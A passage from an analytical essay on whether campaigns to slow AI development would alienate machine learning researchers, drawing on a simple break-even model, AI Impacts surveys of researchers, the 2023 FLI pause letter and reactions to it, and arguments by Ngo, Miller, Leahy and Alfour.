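Suppose that safety researchers join the field at a steady rate of r a year, that none of them leaves, and that advanced AI arrives in T years. Someone who joins in the first year works for nearly T years before it arrives and someone who joins at the end for almost none, so the average is T/2 years. The field recruits rT people, who together do rT²/2 years of work.

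Now suppose that a campaign delays advanced AI by d years but drives away a fraction f of recruits. The total becomes (1 − f)r(T + d)²/2. The campaign breaks even when the two totals are equal, which happens when

f = 1 − (T/(T + d))²

The term is squared because a delay gives everyone longer to work and more people time to join. If advanced AI is 20 years away and the campaign delays it by 2 years, the campaign can lose up to 17 percent of recruits before it does more harm than good.

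That calculation assumes the campaign succeeds. If it has probability p of success and loses the recruits either way, the break-even loss falls to f = 1 − T²/((1 − p)T² + p(T + d)²). When p is 10 percent, the break-even loss drops from 17 percent to about 2 percent. The table gives results for shorter periods, also with a 2-year delay.

| Years until advanced AI | Tolerable loss if the delay is certain | Tolerable loss with one chance in ten |
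|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 2% |
| 10 | 31% | 4% |
| 5 | 49% | 9% |

On these numbers, Byrnes was right to oppose a campaign that he expected to fail. If advocates have a one-in-ten chance of success and AI is 20 years away, losing one recruit in fifty cancels the expected gain. The participant whose forecast moved from 2040 to 2030 also had good reason to reconsider. Counting from 2022, that change raises the loss of recruits that would cancel the gain from 19 to 36 percent if a 2-year delay is certain, and from 2.3 to 5.3 percent if the delay has a one-in-ten chance.

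Some of the model's omissions make a campaign look worse than it is. The model assumes there are no safety researchers at the start. If there are already as many as would join in ten years, and the campaign offends none of them, the tolerable loss for a delay that is sure to happen, with 20 years to go, rises from 17 to 26 percent. The model also ignores the possibility that a campaign might attract people as well as repel them, including some who had never heard of the problem, and that hostility might fade after a year or two. A delay also provides more than researchers' time. Grace pointed out that politics and public opinion can change a lot in a couple of years, and that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years in which somebody might do something useful.

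The model also omits considerations that favour silence. It counts every recruit as equal, but the first people a campaign drives away might be senior researchers whose names attract others, or employees with access to the newest systems. It also ignores growth, and in a young field researchers train and recruit their successors. If the field would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year for 20 years, and resentment cuts that to 18 percent, it will need almost exactly 2 extra years to reach the same size. A small but lasting drop in the growth rate could therefore cancel out the whole benefit of a successful 2-year delay, at least by that measure. The delay might also slow only the careful companies, as Alexander feared. Safety researchers would then gain time, but the companies most willing to listen to them would lose their lead.

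The answer then depends on f, which Byrnes, Alexander and Grace did not estimate. Alexander's stronger headwinds might mean a loss of 1 percent or 50 percent. If AI is 20 years away and a campaign has a one in ten chance of delaying it, the campaign would be worthwhile at a 1 percent loss but a disaster at 50 percent.

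## What machine learning researchers say about safety work and the speed of AI

No one yet knows what share of recruits a slowdown campaign would drive away. But several surveys have asked machine learning researchers what they think of safety research, and a few have asked how fast they want AI to move. The most useful are by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, who have asked researchers publishing at leading conferences nearly the same questions since 2016. The answers bear on two claims behind the fear of alienating researchers: that they would see a call to slow down as an attack on their work, and that they would then turn against safety research as well.

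### Support for safety research

For the 2016 survey, Grace wrote to people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. She surveyed authors at the same two conferences in the summer of 2022, and about 20,000 authors at six venues in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the two later rounds and compare them with the first. They define AI safety research as any AI-related research that aims mainly to minimise risks rather than improve capabilities, and ask how much society should prioritise it, relative to how much it does now.

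| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Want society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Only a random part of each sample got the question about priorities: 167 people in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023.

The 2016 survey answers come closest to describing the field that safety advocates were afraid of offending, because the respondents had published in the year of the Puerto Rico conference. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on the survey, only 12 percent wanted society to give safety research less priority. About two in five were content with the existing level, which was very low. These answers look more like the indifference GiveWell found in 2014 than like hostility.

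Respondents can approve of safety research in a questionnaire without doing any, though, and the definition is broad enough to include research that has little to do with superintelligence. In a more demanding set of questions, respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system will do exactly what people ask, even when that isn't what they meant. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many researchers evidently approved of safety research but saw no special reason to do it themselves. Advocates would have struggled to recruit them even if nobody had mentioned slowing AI.

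### How dangerous researchers think AI is

The surveys also ask respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and its median probability has been 5 percent in every survey. The mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Answers varied little with seniority.

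Results from other surveys vary. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), produced a median estimate of 2 percent for the worst outcome. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That survey took place before ChatGPT was released, so the concern was not just a reaction to it.

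Leaders of the AI safety movement are much gloomier. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 of them was a 25 percent probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who say 5 percent and people who say 25 percent can easily agree to fund more safety research, but they are less likely to agree on whether to give up years of AI's benefits.

Critics dispute the 5 percent figure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the questions about extinction bring up a scenario respondents might never have raised themselves. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that people who had barely thought about the social impact of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so the figure did not come from a concerned minority.

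A team at University College London avoided the framing problem by asking over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered, "Our survey suggests not". On a separate question, 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent saw them as equal and 9 percent saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The team thought that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out the range of views in the field, and published its full analysis in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). According to AI Impacts, only 4 percent of the researchers the team approached responded.

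The London results are compatible with Grace's, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about something more likely or sooner. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any of the ten other scenarios. A safety advocate who talks only about extinction is therefore raising a risk that many researchers accept in principle but few worry about most.

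Grace's surveys also give some support to the fear. She asked researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", down from 59 percent in 2022. Most researchers wanted more safety research, but most also attributed concerns about AI largely to misunderstanding. A researcher who holds both opinions might well see a public demand for a slowdown as another misunderstanding, which is close to what Byrnes predicted. However, considering someone mistaken is less hostile than considering them an enemy, and the question did not ask about machine learning researchers who share the concern.

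### Faster or slower

In 2023 Grace's team asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Five percent chose "much slower", 30 percent "somewhat slower", 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent "somewhat faster" and 16 percent "much faster". Slightly more respondents chose a faster rate than a slower one, and about three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower".

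Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so their answers did not reflect Alexander's worry that a slowdown would only make the careful companies lose their lead. A real proposal would have raised doubts about China and enforcement, and probably fewer than 35 percent would have supported it at the time.

Even so, anyone who assumes that researchers oppose slowing AI would be wrong about a third of the field. The figures also show that opinions about safety and speed are partly independent. Seventy percent of respondents wanted more safety research, but only 35 percent wanted slower progress. If the random groups that answered each question were alike, at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not want slower progress, and at least 9 percent of all respondents wanted both more safety research and faster AI. People in either group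 could reject a call to slow down and still support safety research.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also found that researchers prefer safeguards to prohibitions, though on the narrower subject of AI that might have experiences of its own. Around 250 AI researchers rated each statement, with negative numbers for disagreement. On average, they agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now (0.79), disagreed that developers should never build such systems (−0.70), disagreed more strongly with a government ban (−0.91), and were almost neutral on regulation now (−0.09). Many respondents may have thought conscious AI too remote to ban, so they might answer differently about systems they already find dangerous.

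Some machine learning researchers do say they would refuse certain work. In the 2019 survey, 31 percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Like the 2015 weapons letter, this finding concerns only one use of AI.

More recent evidence suggests growing support for restraint. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though they disagreed about appropriate governance. The academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the company researchers. This fits poorly with the usual fear of alienating researchers, because company staff have the most to lose financially from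 a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to pace AI development.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The earlier question, which found 35 percent support, covered all AI progress, while the new one covered only the most advanced systems, which a researcher could want to restrain without giving up anything in their own work. The higher figure therefore does not necessarily mean that support had risen.

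This is only weak evidence of how the field would have answered in 2015. Grace did not ask about speed until eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, and opinions about AI had changed quickly by then. Respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the October 2023 survey. In 2016 the median respondent also gave extremely good outcomes a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the later rounds. People who expected advanced AI in 45 years, and expected more good from it, had less reason to want a delay, so support for one was probably lower then. These figures don't measure how angrily they would have reacted to the suggestion.

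### Before and after the pause letter

FLI published its letter calling for a pause in March 2023, between two of Grace's surveys, so comparing the surveys is a rough test of whether a prominent call for a slowdown turns researchers against safety research. In the summer of 2022, 68 percent of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, compared with 70 percent seven months after the letter.

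With groups of 263 and 1,329 people, the margin of error on that two-point rise is about six points. Support may have fallen slightly, but a fall of more than about four points is unlikely. The later survey covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest.

This is better evidence about the third claim than any opinion on speed, because a researcher's preferred speed does not reveal how they would react to being campaigned against. However, ChatGPT came out in the same interval and could have offset any drop in support for safety research caused by the letter. The question also would not detect a researcher who still thinks society should fund safety work but no longer wants anything to do with the people who signed the letter. Byrnes was worried about such researchers, who stop listening to future outreach.

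### Who answers the surveys

About five in six of the researchers Grace's team contacted did not take part. This matters more than usual because researchers who already disliked safety advocates had good reason to ignore an email from AI Impacts.

Grace tried to limit response bias in the 2023 survey. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and she paid people to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished, so few quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of superhuman machines. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond than others and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their lower response rate made the survey understate concern.

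Most of these checks test whether worried people were overrepresented. Whether hostile people skipped the survey matters more for the fear of alienating researchers. Grace knew of a few people who had declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be around 10 percent of those who did not respond, though she thought this unlikely.

Suppose the poll was right, none of these people wanted more safety research, and everyone else who ignored the invitation resembled those who accepted. The objectors would then be 8.5 percent of everyone contacted, and support for more safety research would fall only slightly, from 70 to 64 percent. But these percentages count a famous professor and a first-year doctoral student equally, and a few hostile people who hire staff or review papers could do damage out of proportion to their number.

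### What persuades researchers

Surveys record researchers' opinions but not how they respond to an argument. Vael Gates, then at Stanford, studied these responses by interviewing around 100 AI experts about their views on AI risk, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In 2022 Gates and Collin Burns, a graduate student at Berkeley, also ran a pilot study that asked 28 machine learning researchers how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each of several written and recorded introductions to AI safety.

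The researchers preferred technical introductions written for a machine learning audience, usually by people in the field, to philosophical ones. They liked a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt most and a long report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith least.

The study cannot separate researchers' reactions to alarm from their reactions to length, style or the author's profession, so it does not show that they dislike alarm. Steinhardt's essays defend thought experiments about future AI, which many engineers distrust. His readers may have accepted a strange idea because a colleague explained it in familiar terms. The ranking also comes from only 28 people, and the study tested explanations of the risk, not requests to slow down. It supports the approach of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* more clearly than it supports silence about speed.

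Unfamiliarity may explain part of the resistance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. If learning about these ideas makes people concerned, patient teaching should work, as Byrnes hoped. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and the survey does not establish which came first.

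In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of a meeting in October 2026 suggests why technical writing appeals to researchers. The author writes that the AI winters left academics preferring rigorous results today to predictions about tomorrow. Researchers with that training would distrust an argument about superintelligence whether it was frightening or hopeful. The author thinks academics are still a little more cautious than others, but that AI can now do so much that little speculation is needed. Some academics expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough and "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

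One former researcher at a large technology company's AI lab thought arguments hardly mattered. In a 2022 forum discussion, the researcher claimed that most scientists and engineers would rather not think about ethics at work, and do so to the extent that others reward them for it. The researcher said that mentioning the dangers of advanced AI to colleagues, even over lunch, had been a faux pas because it distracted people from their work, implied that the work was harmful, and marked the speaker as one of an unpopular crowd. The same colleagues accepted responsibility for fairness in AI systems, which the researcher attributed to their wider community already caring about it.

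This is one person's recollection, from a group that was not working on anything close to human-level AI. If it is broadly right, some of the fear is more plausible, because people who adopt a cause for social reasons could drop it for the same reasons. A widely mocked campaign could then hurt safety research even among people who had no objection to its content. But the colleagues took offence although nobody had asked them to slow down, so silence about speed had not protected safety advocates. Social approval could also shift the other way, and asking for a slowdown would stop being embarrassing if enough respected researchers endorsed one.

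### What safety researchers regret

Some AI safety experts think their own movement has put people off. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research nonprofit FAR AI published in 2024, draws on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each of them what big mistakes the movement had made. Common answers included relying too heavily on theoretical arguments, being too insular, and "putting people off by pushing weird or extreme views".

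Advocating an unhelpful pause was a separate common answer. Some of the people who gave it may have thought that a pause would achieve nothing, whether or not it offended anybody. The experts did not agree on what the movement's mistakes were. Some thought it had made the opposite mistake to alienating developers, by supporting the leading AI companies and so helping to start a race between them. Others regretted that it had long ignored policy.

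These interviews are evidence of what safety researchers believed about their audience, but no one from that audience was interviewed. The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. Many participants criticised MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with blunt warnings, and it had little chance to reply.

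## The March 2023 pause letter and the field's reaction

In March 2023 FLI asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. At its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, FLI had won over machine learning researchers without asking anyone to slow down. The 2023 letter was the most public test yet of the fear that calling for a slowdown would alienate those researchers.

### What the signatories asked for

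The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If the labs did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

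The letter clearly called for a slowdown, but it kept much of the beneficial-AI framing. The signatories cited the Asilomar principles, asked for public money for safety research, and wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". They looked forward to a "long AI summer" of enjoying what the field had already built, a friendly phrase for researchers who remembered the AI winters. They also noted OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power, and replied that "that point is now".

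Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter became public, stressed that the letter was addressed to "a very small pool of actors". Hardly anyone could afford to train a model larger than GPT-4, so nearly every machine learning researcher could have complied without changing anything. That makes the letter a milder test of whether calls to slow AI alienate researchers than the all-out campaign Scott Alexander had imagined in 2022. It was a harder test than the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, though, because it concerned the work that the field found most exciting. The pause could also look open-ended. One LessWrong commenter predicted that after six months the signatories would say they were unconvinced and ask for six more.

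### Who signed, and why FLI changed course

The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The scientists who signed included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network, and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning. Three researchers at DeepMind signed, including Viktoriya Krakovna, although their employer was one of the few companies being asked to stop. Bengio and Russell had advised FLI's staff on the text.

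Several signatories had sounded very different in 2015. Bart Selman had told a reporter that superintelligence was not that big a worry, and Nate Soares had assured ITIF's audience that nobody was calling for an end to AI work. Either their opinions had changed or they had been discreet earlier. There is direct evidence that at least Bengio's opinion changed. Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes him in April 2023 as saying that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago", and that an unexpected acceleration had changed his mind.

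Max Tegmark gave his own reasons six months later, in an interview with the news site Semafor. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, reports him saying that people had a great deal of pent-up anxiety about AI but were afraid to express it in case others branded them "Luddite scaremongers". His main goal was to make it safe to discuss whether to slow some things down. He had noticed the same fear before Puerto Rico and had responded then by making safety sound as unthreatening as possible, but in 2023 he decided to speak out.

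He also told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. It was convenient to say this in September, when it was clear that no pause had happened. In a podcast recorded a few hours before the letter came out, he had called a coordinated pause the only chance to make the necessary changes and described the competition between developers as a "suicide race". He may have believed both things, since people do ask for what they think is necessary without expecting to get it.

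Tegmark had come to think there was less time left. In 2017 he had called slowing technology unrealistic and perhaps undesirable, but by 2023 company leaders and colleagues were telling him that human-level AI might be a year or two away. FLI's staff also believed that the companies would privately welcome a pause and kept going only because their rivals did. Neither explanation for the letter involves a new opinion about how researchers would take it.

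Other safety advocates were apparently still as cautious as before. A campaigner for a pause later said in an interview that FLI would never have published the letter if it had listened to what everybody in the community was telling it. The campaigner thought holding it back would have been a huge mistake, because the public turned out to be ready to hear it.

### Hostile reactions

*Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023), published the day after the letter appeared, noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had hardly responded and that much of the commentary was critical. Some of the trouble had little to do with slowing AI. Somebody had shared the letter on social media too early, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had registered a new AI company on 9 March, so people could easily suspect he wanted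 time to catch up. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose paper on the dangers of large language models the letter cites first, objected that the letter fed the hype about AI and distracted from harms already happening.

The best-known opponents inside machine learning were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng. On 7 April they held an online discussion titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). According to the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun's first reaction was that a call to delay research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He compared it to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for the intellectual decline of a region that had led the world in mathematics.

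Ng's objections were more practical. He argued that a model better than GPT-4 would help many people in education and health care, so delaying it would do harm. He said competing companies and countries would not agree to slow down, and that a law forcing them to would be "terrible innovation policy". He also thought human-level AI might be 30 to 50 years away, in which case a six-month pause would make no difference. LeCun agreed that it was far off, and asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist.

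FLI had cited the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s as a precedent. Horvitz and Selman had declined to follow that precedent in 2009, and Ng rejected it too. He said that a virus really could escape from a laboratory and infect people, whereas an AI would have to outwit billions of people who did not want it to harm them, which he found implausible for decades or maybe centuries.

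Ng and LeCun clearly heard the letter as an attack on progress in their field, as Steven Byrnes would have predicted, but they did not go on to reject safety research. Ng said that "doubling down on AI safety" would be more constructive than a pause, and LeCun agreed. Ng would also have welcomed more transparency, auditing and public funding for basic research. He called Bengio a friend, and LeCun thought many of the signatories had reasonable worries about systems that are hard to control or that generate made-up information.

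LeCun's objection was narrower than his talk of obscurantism suggests. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone, but he also described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, because the company no longer revealed how its models worked. By that definition, the letter barely affected research. Ng called the proposal "a blanket pause", although it was narrower than that. Apparently even experts who had read the letter could treat a narrow request as a general one, so careful drafting gives safety advocates only limited protection against being misread.

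Ng was harsher in his newsletter. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* contrasted "most of us", who had been building useful systems, with the "AI doomsayers" who had stoked widespread fear. Safety advocates had long dreaded that researchers would see them as a hostile faction, and now a famous researcher was describing them as one. But Ng had been telling people for years that worry about AI was a harmful distraction, and LeCun was already the most vocal sceptic in 2015. FLI had therefore annoyed two existing opponents rather than lost two allies, and their own conversation suggests that both still wanted more safety work.

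### The letter from AAAI's presidents

The leaders of AAAI, the field's main scientific society, were more polite. Nineteen of its past, present and incoming presidents soon published their own letter, offering "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field". They did not mention a pause or FLI. They praised AI's uses in cancer screening and weather prediction, acknowledged errors, bias, lost jobs and misuse, and encouraged AAAI's members to expand their work on "AI safety and reliability", including its longer-term effects.

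The presidents probably meant the word "balanced" as a gentle rebuke. They also asked governments to make sure that scientists had the resources to study large models, which is closer to the opposite of a pause. Yet they responded to a call for slower AI by recommending more safety research. Eric Horvitz, Tom Mitchell, Tom Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, who all signed, had supported some version of that position for years. Selman signed both letters, so he evidently saw no contradiction between them.

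These are established people with reputations to protect, and a society's former presidents are unlikely to denounce safety in public. LessWrong commenters worried more about the engineers who build the models. One called the letter "probably significantly net negative" because of its effect on capabilities researchers who disliked it. The commenter could imagine them rushing harder if they thought the law would target them, and expected the false signatures to make the reaction worse. Others feared that FLI was crying wolf and would find it harder to get attention when the danger was more obvious. The first commenter did not name anyone who was rushing. AI companies did hurry in the following months, but they had been hurrying since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and competition is enough to explain it.

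### The statement on extinction risk

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The blog post *AI #14* notes that the heads of all three leading AI labs signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hundreds of academics and executives also signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had not signed the pause letter, but he had left Google that spring to talk openly about the risks. The blogger also observed that no one laughed this time when a reporter asked about extinction at the White House.

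The organisers of the Puerto Rico letter had avoided even the word "risk", but in May 2023, while the argument over the pause continued, many of the most eminent people in the field signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction. If the pause letter had made safety disreputable, the Center for AI Safety should have had trouble finding signatures for that statement.

Signing the statement on AI extinction did not commit anyone to a particular remedy, so the head of an AI company could sign it and keep training larger models. A commenter on the forum thread *Statement on AI Extinction*, who had also signed the pause letter, thought that a short, simple statement made it easier to build a broad coalition, and that checking fewer, well-known names avoided FLI's problem with false signatures. The difference between who signed the letter and who signed the statement fits Katja Grace's surveys,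 in which researchers who worried about AI often did not want it to slow down. It also suggests that by 2023 advocates lost more support by asking for a stop than by raising alarm.

### Whether researchers shunned safety work

If the pause letter drove people out of AI safety, the loss should eventually show up in the size of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40 percent a year. In 2025, 489 of them worked on policy, governance and advocacy, a group that began to grow faster around 2023. The other 600 or so did technical research, about 50 percent more people than the whole field employed in 2022.

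The same analysis found that the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300. Researchers choose these labels themselves and colleagues can see them, so they would presumably avoid embarrassing ones. AI safety fellowships also had many applicants by 2026. One writer on the movement's training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete such fellowships that year, and found that many programmes accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

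These figures rule out a collapse, but they could easily hide a moderate loss. If the letter put off one potential recruit in ten, the field would have added about 780 people without it instead of 700, and a comparison of 2022 with 2025 would not reveal the difference. Fellowship applicants are also mostly early in their careers, and a professor or senior engineer who quietly decided to avoid the movement would not appear in any of these figures.

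Alexander had warned that companies might stop supporting their own safety teams. In July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter, OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling superhuman AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI dissolved the team the following May, after both leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the company had put products ahead of safety, and he did not blame outside campaigners. The episode suggests that a company's safety team depends more on its managers' priorities than on whether safety advocates have been polite to the company.

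None of this evidence isolates the letter's effect, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were changing people's minds at the same time. They made the danger seem closer, brought money and students into AI of every kind, and led Bengio to sign. They could have caused all the growth in safety work and hidden any harm the letter did. Separating the effects would require comparing researchers who had heard about the letter with similar ones who had not, and there can't have been many who had not by April 2023.

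The confusion affects claims that the letter succeeded just as much. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) says the organisation's letter, which by then had more than 30,000 signatures, "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It lists what followed: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, and emergency meetings at the White House. Politicians would surely have held hearings about ChatGPT anyway, though perhaps with less talk of catastrophe.

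No company paused because of the letter, so any benefit had to come from the change in public debate. FLI probably thought that change was worthwhile, since it went further in October 2025 and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it was safe. Hinton signed the 2025 statement. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, reports polling in which 64 percent of respondents agreed with this position and 5 percent preferred the status quo.

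Few people defended the six-month pause itself. In September 2023 a forum for effective altruists held a week of debate on pausing AI, and its organisers could not find anyone to argue for FLI's proposal, although several participants had signed the letter. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Computing power would also keep accumulating during a short pause, so models trained afterwards might improve more abruptly.

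### Ngo's two scenarios

Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the most careful version of the alienation fear in that week's debate. He described two ways the safety movement might develop. In one, it becomes the community that knows most about the newest AI systems. The brightest young researchers join for the interesting conversations, much as early hackers were drawn to computers, and absorb the main ideas about safety. When the public demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to write it.

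In the other scenario, the movement comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people but repels many of the most able. Researchers who visit are told that they are "worse than Hitler", which Ngo said had happened to a friend of his. Members feel guilty about paying for ChatGPT. Just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power, safety advocates obstruct useful alignment research because it might also make AI more capable. The regulations they win are full of loopholes because they care more about making a statement than about the details.

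Ngo admitted that he was exaggerating. He also said he would like AI to develop more slowly, and that he wasn't asking advocates to stop, only to think about how to avoid the second outcome. A movement that campaigns will attract campaigners, whose habits may drive away people who like to tinker with models. He asked, "Can you imagine hacker culture developing amongst people who were boycotting computers?" His account improves on Byrnes's because it doesn't require researchers to take offence at a request.

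One reader replied that the scenarios would be just as persuasive with the outcomes reversed. A technical community might make slow progress, fail to prevent disaster, and train many people who then work on capabilities. A campaigning community might build alliances, change national laws and move hundreds of billions of dollars, as environmentalists have for clean energy. Ngo accepted the point about clean energy, but thought money would do less for alignment, where progress is harder to measure and funding is not the main constraint.

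Another reader thought Ngo had misread why people were calling for a pause. In this reader's view, they expected advanced AI sooner and so saw less chance of finishing technical research in time, but they had not given up on it. The reader also guessed that environmentalism had taken at least five years to go bad, and that AI safety might not have that long, in which case the cultural damage would come too late to matter much. Others defended the people who would not pay for ChatGPT, comparing them to climate activists who don't fly and are therefore harder to dismiss as hypocrites.

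Ngo's only evidence is two anecdotes and an analogy, and he had an obvious interest in the matter, which he declared. The growth of technical safety research up to 2025 looks more like his first scenario than his second. But he was worried about the movement's culture and the quality of its recruits, which can't be judged from the number of researchers.

### Miller's case for stigma

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that hostility between the public and AI researchers might be what would slow AI down. In a May 2023 essay, he predicted that AI would provoke a moral backlash once it took white-collar jobs, supplied disturbing kinds of pornography, or helped someone commit a spectacular act of violence. He expected the public to see AI research as evil and shun the people who do it.

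He then described how this would deprive the field of people, money and suppliers. Talented people would leave first, Miller argued, because AI researchers are used to money and admiration and could easily move to computer games or cybersecurity. Researchers in subjects such as behaviour genetics, by contrast, have had decades to get used to hostility. Investors would avoid AI companies as they avoid tobacco, and landlords, lawyers and chip suppliers would not want to be associated with them. Laws would come last, because governments find it easier to ban what people already find disgusting, as with chemical weapons and human cloning.

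The essay was a forecast, and Miller wrote that he was taking no position on whether a backlash would be good. But in the comments he said he wanted "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades without getting anyone physically hurt. A reader who shared his aims doubted that anybody could control public anger so precisely, and feared that most people would realise their jobs were at risk only when it was too late to act.

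Byrnes and Ngo see driving researchers away as a drawback of a campaign, while Miller sees it as the way the campaign works. Who is right depends largely on whether the goal is to solve the technical problem or to make a solution unnecessary. Stigma would have an unwelcome effect even on Miller's terms, because the researchers most sensitive to moral disapproval would tend to leave first, and those who stayed would care less what others thought of them and perhaps less about safety. Stigma might also fall on safety researchers, who use the same models and often work for the same companies.

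### Leahy and Alfour on tactical silence

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and had signed the pause letter, thought the movement had a problem with honesty. In an October 2023 essay, he and Gabriel Alfour described an argument they kept hearing from safety advocates, investors and politicians. These people said that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be great but wouldn't happen, and that anyone who asked for it would sound extreme and lose influence over more modest measures. They concluded that it was better to recommend the modest measures and keep quiet about wanting a stop, without telling outright lies.

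Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because in their view people lie whenever they hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads others, whatever their intentions. They also thought it was bad strategy. When they argued for a halt, opponents told them that most safety experts disagreed, and the experts' silence made this believable. The silence also made a halt seem extreme, which gave each person a reason to keep quiet.

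Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to put specified safeguards in place before it builds models with certain dangerous abilities. They accused safety advocates of praising these policies much more loudly than the advocates admitted wanting a stop. Amodei had described a moratorium as the extreme position, and companies could use the advocates' praise to support that view.

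The most popular reply was that this is not what "lying" means. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another reader argued that no social movement has succeeded without compromise. A third asked whether most of the accused believed that progress should stop. If they didn't, the essay was treating ordinary disagreement as dishonesty.

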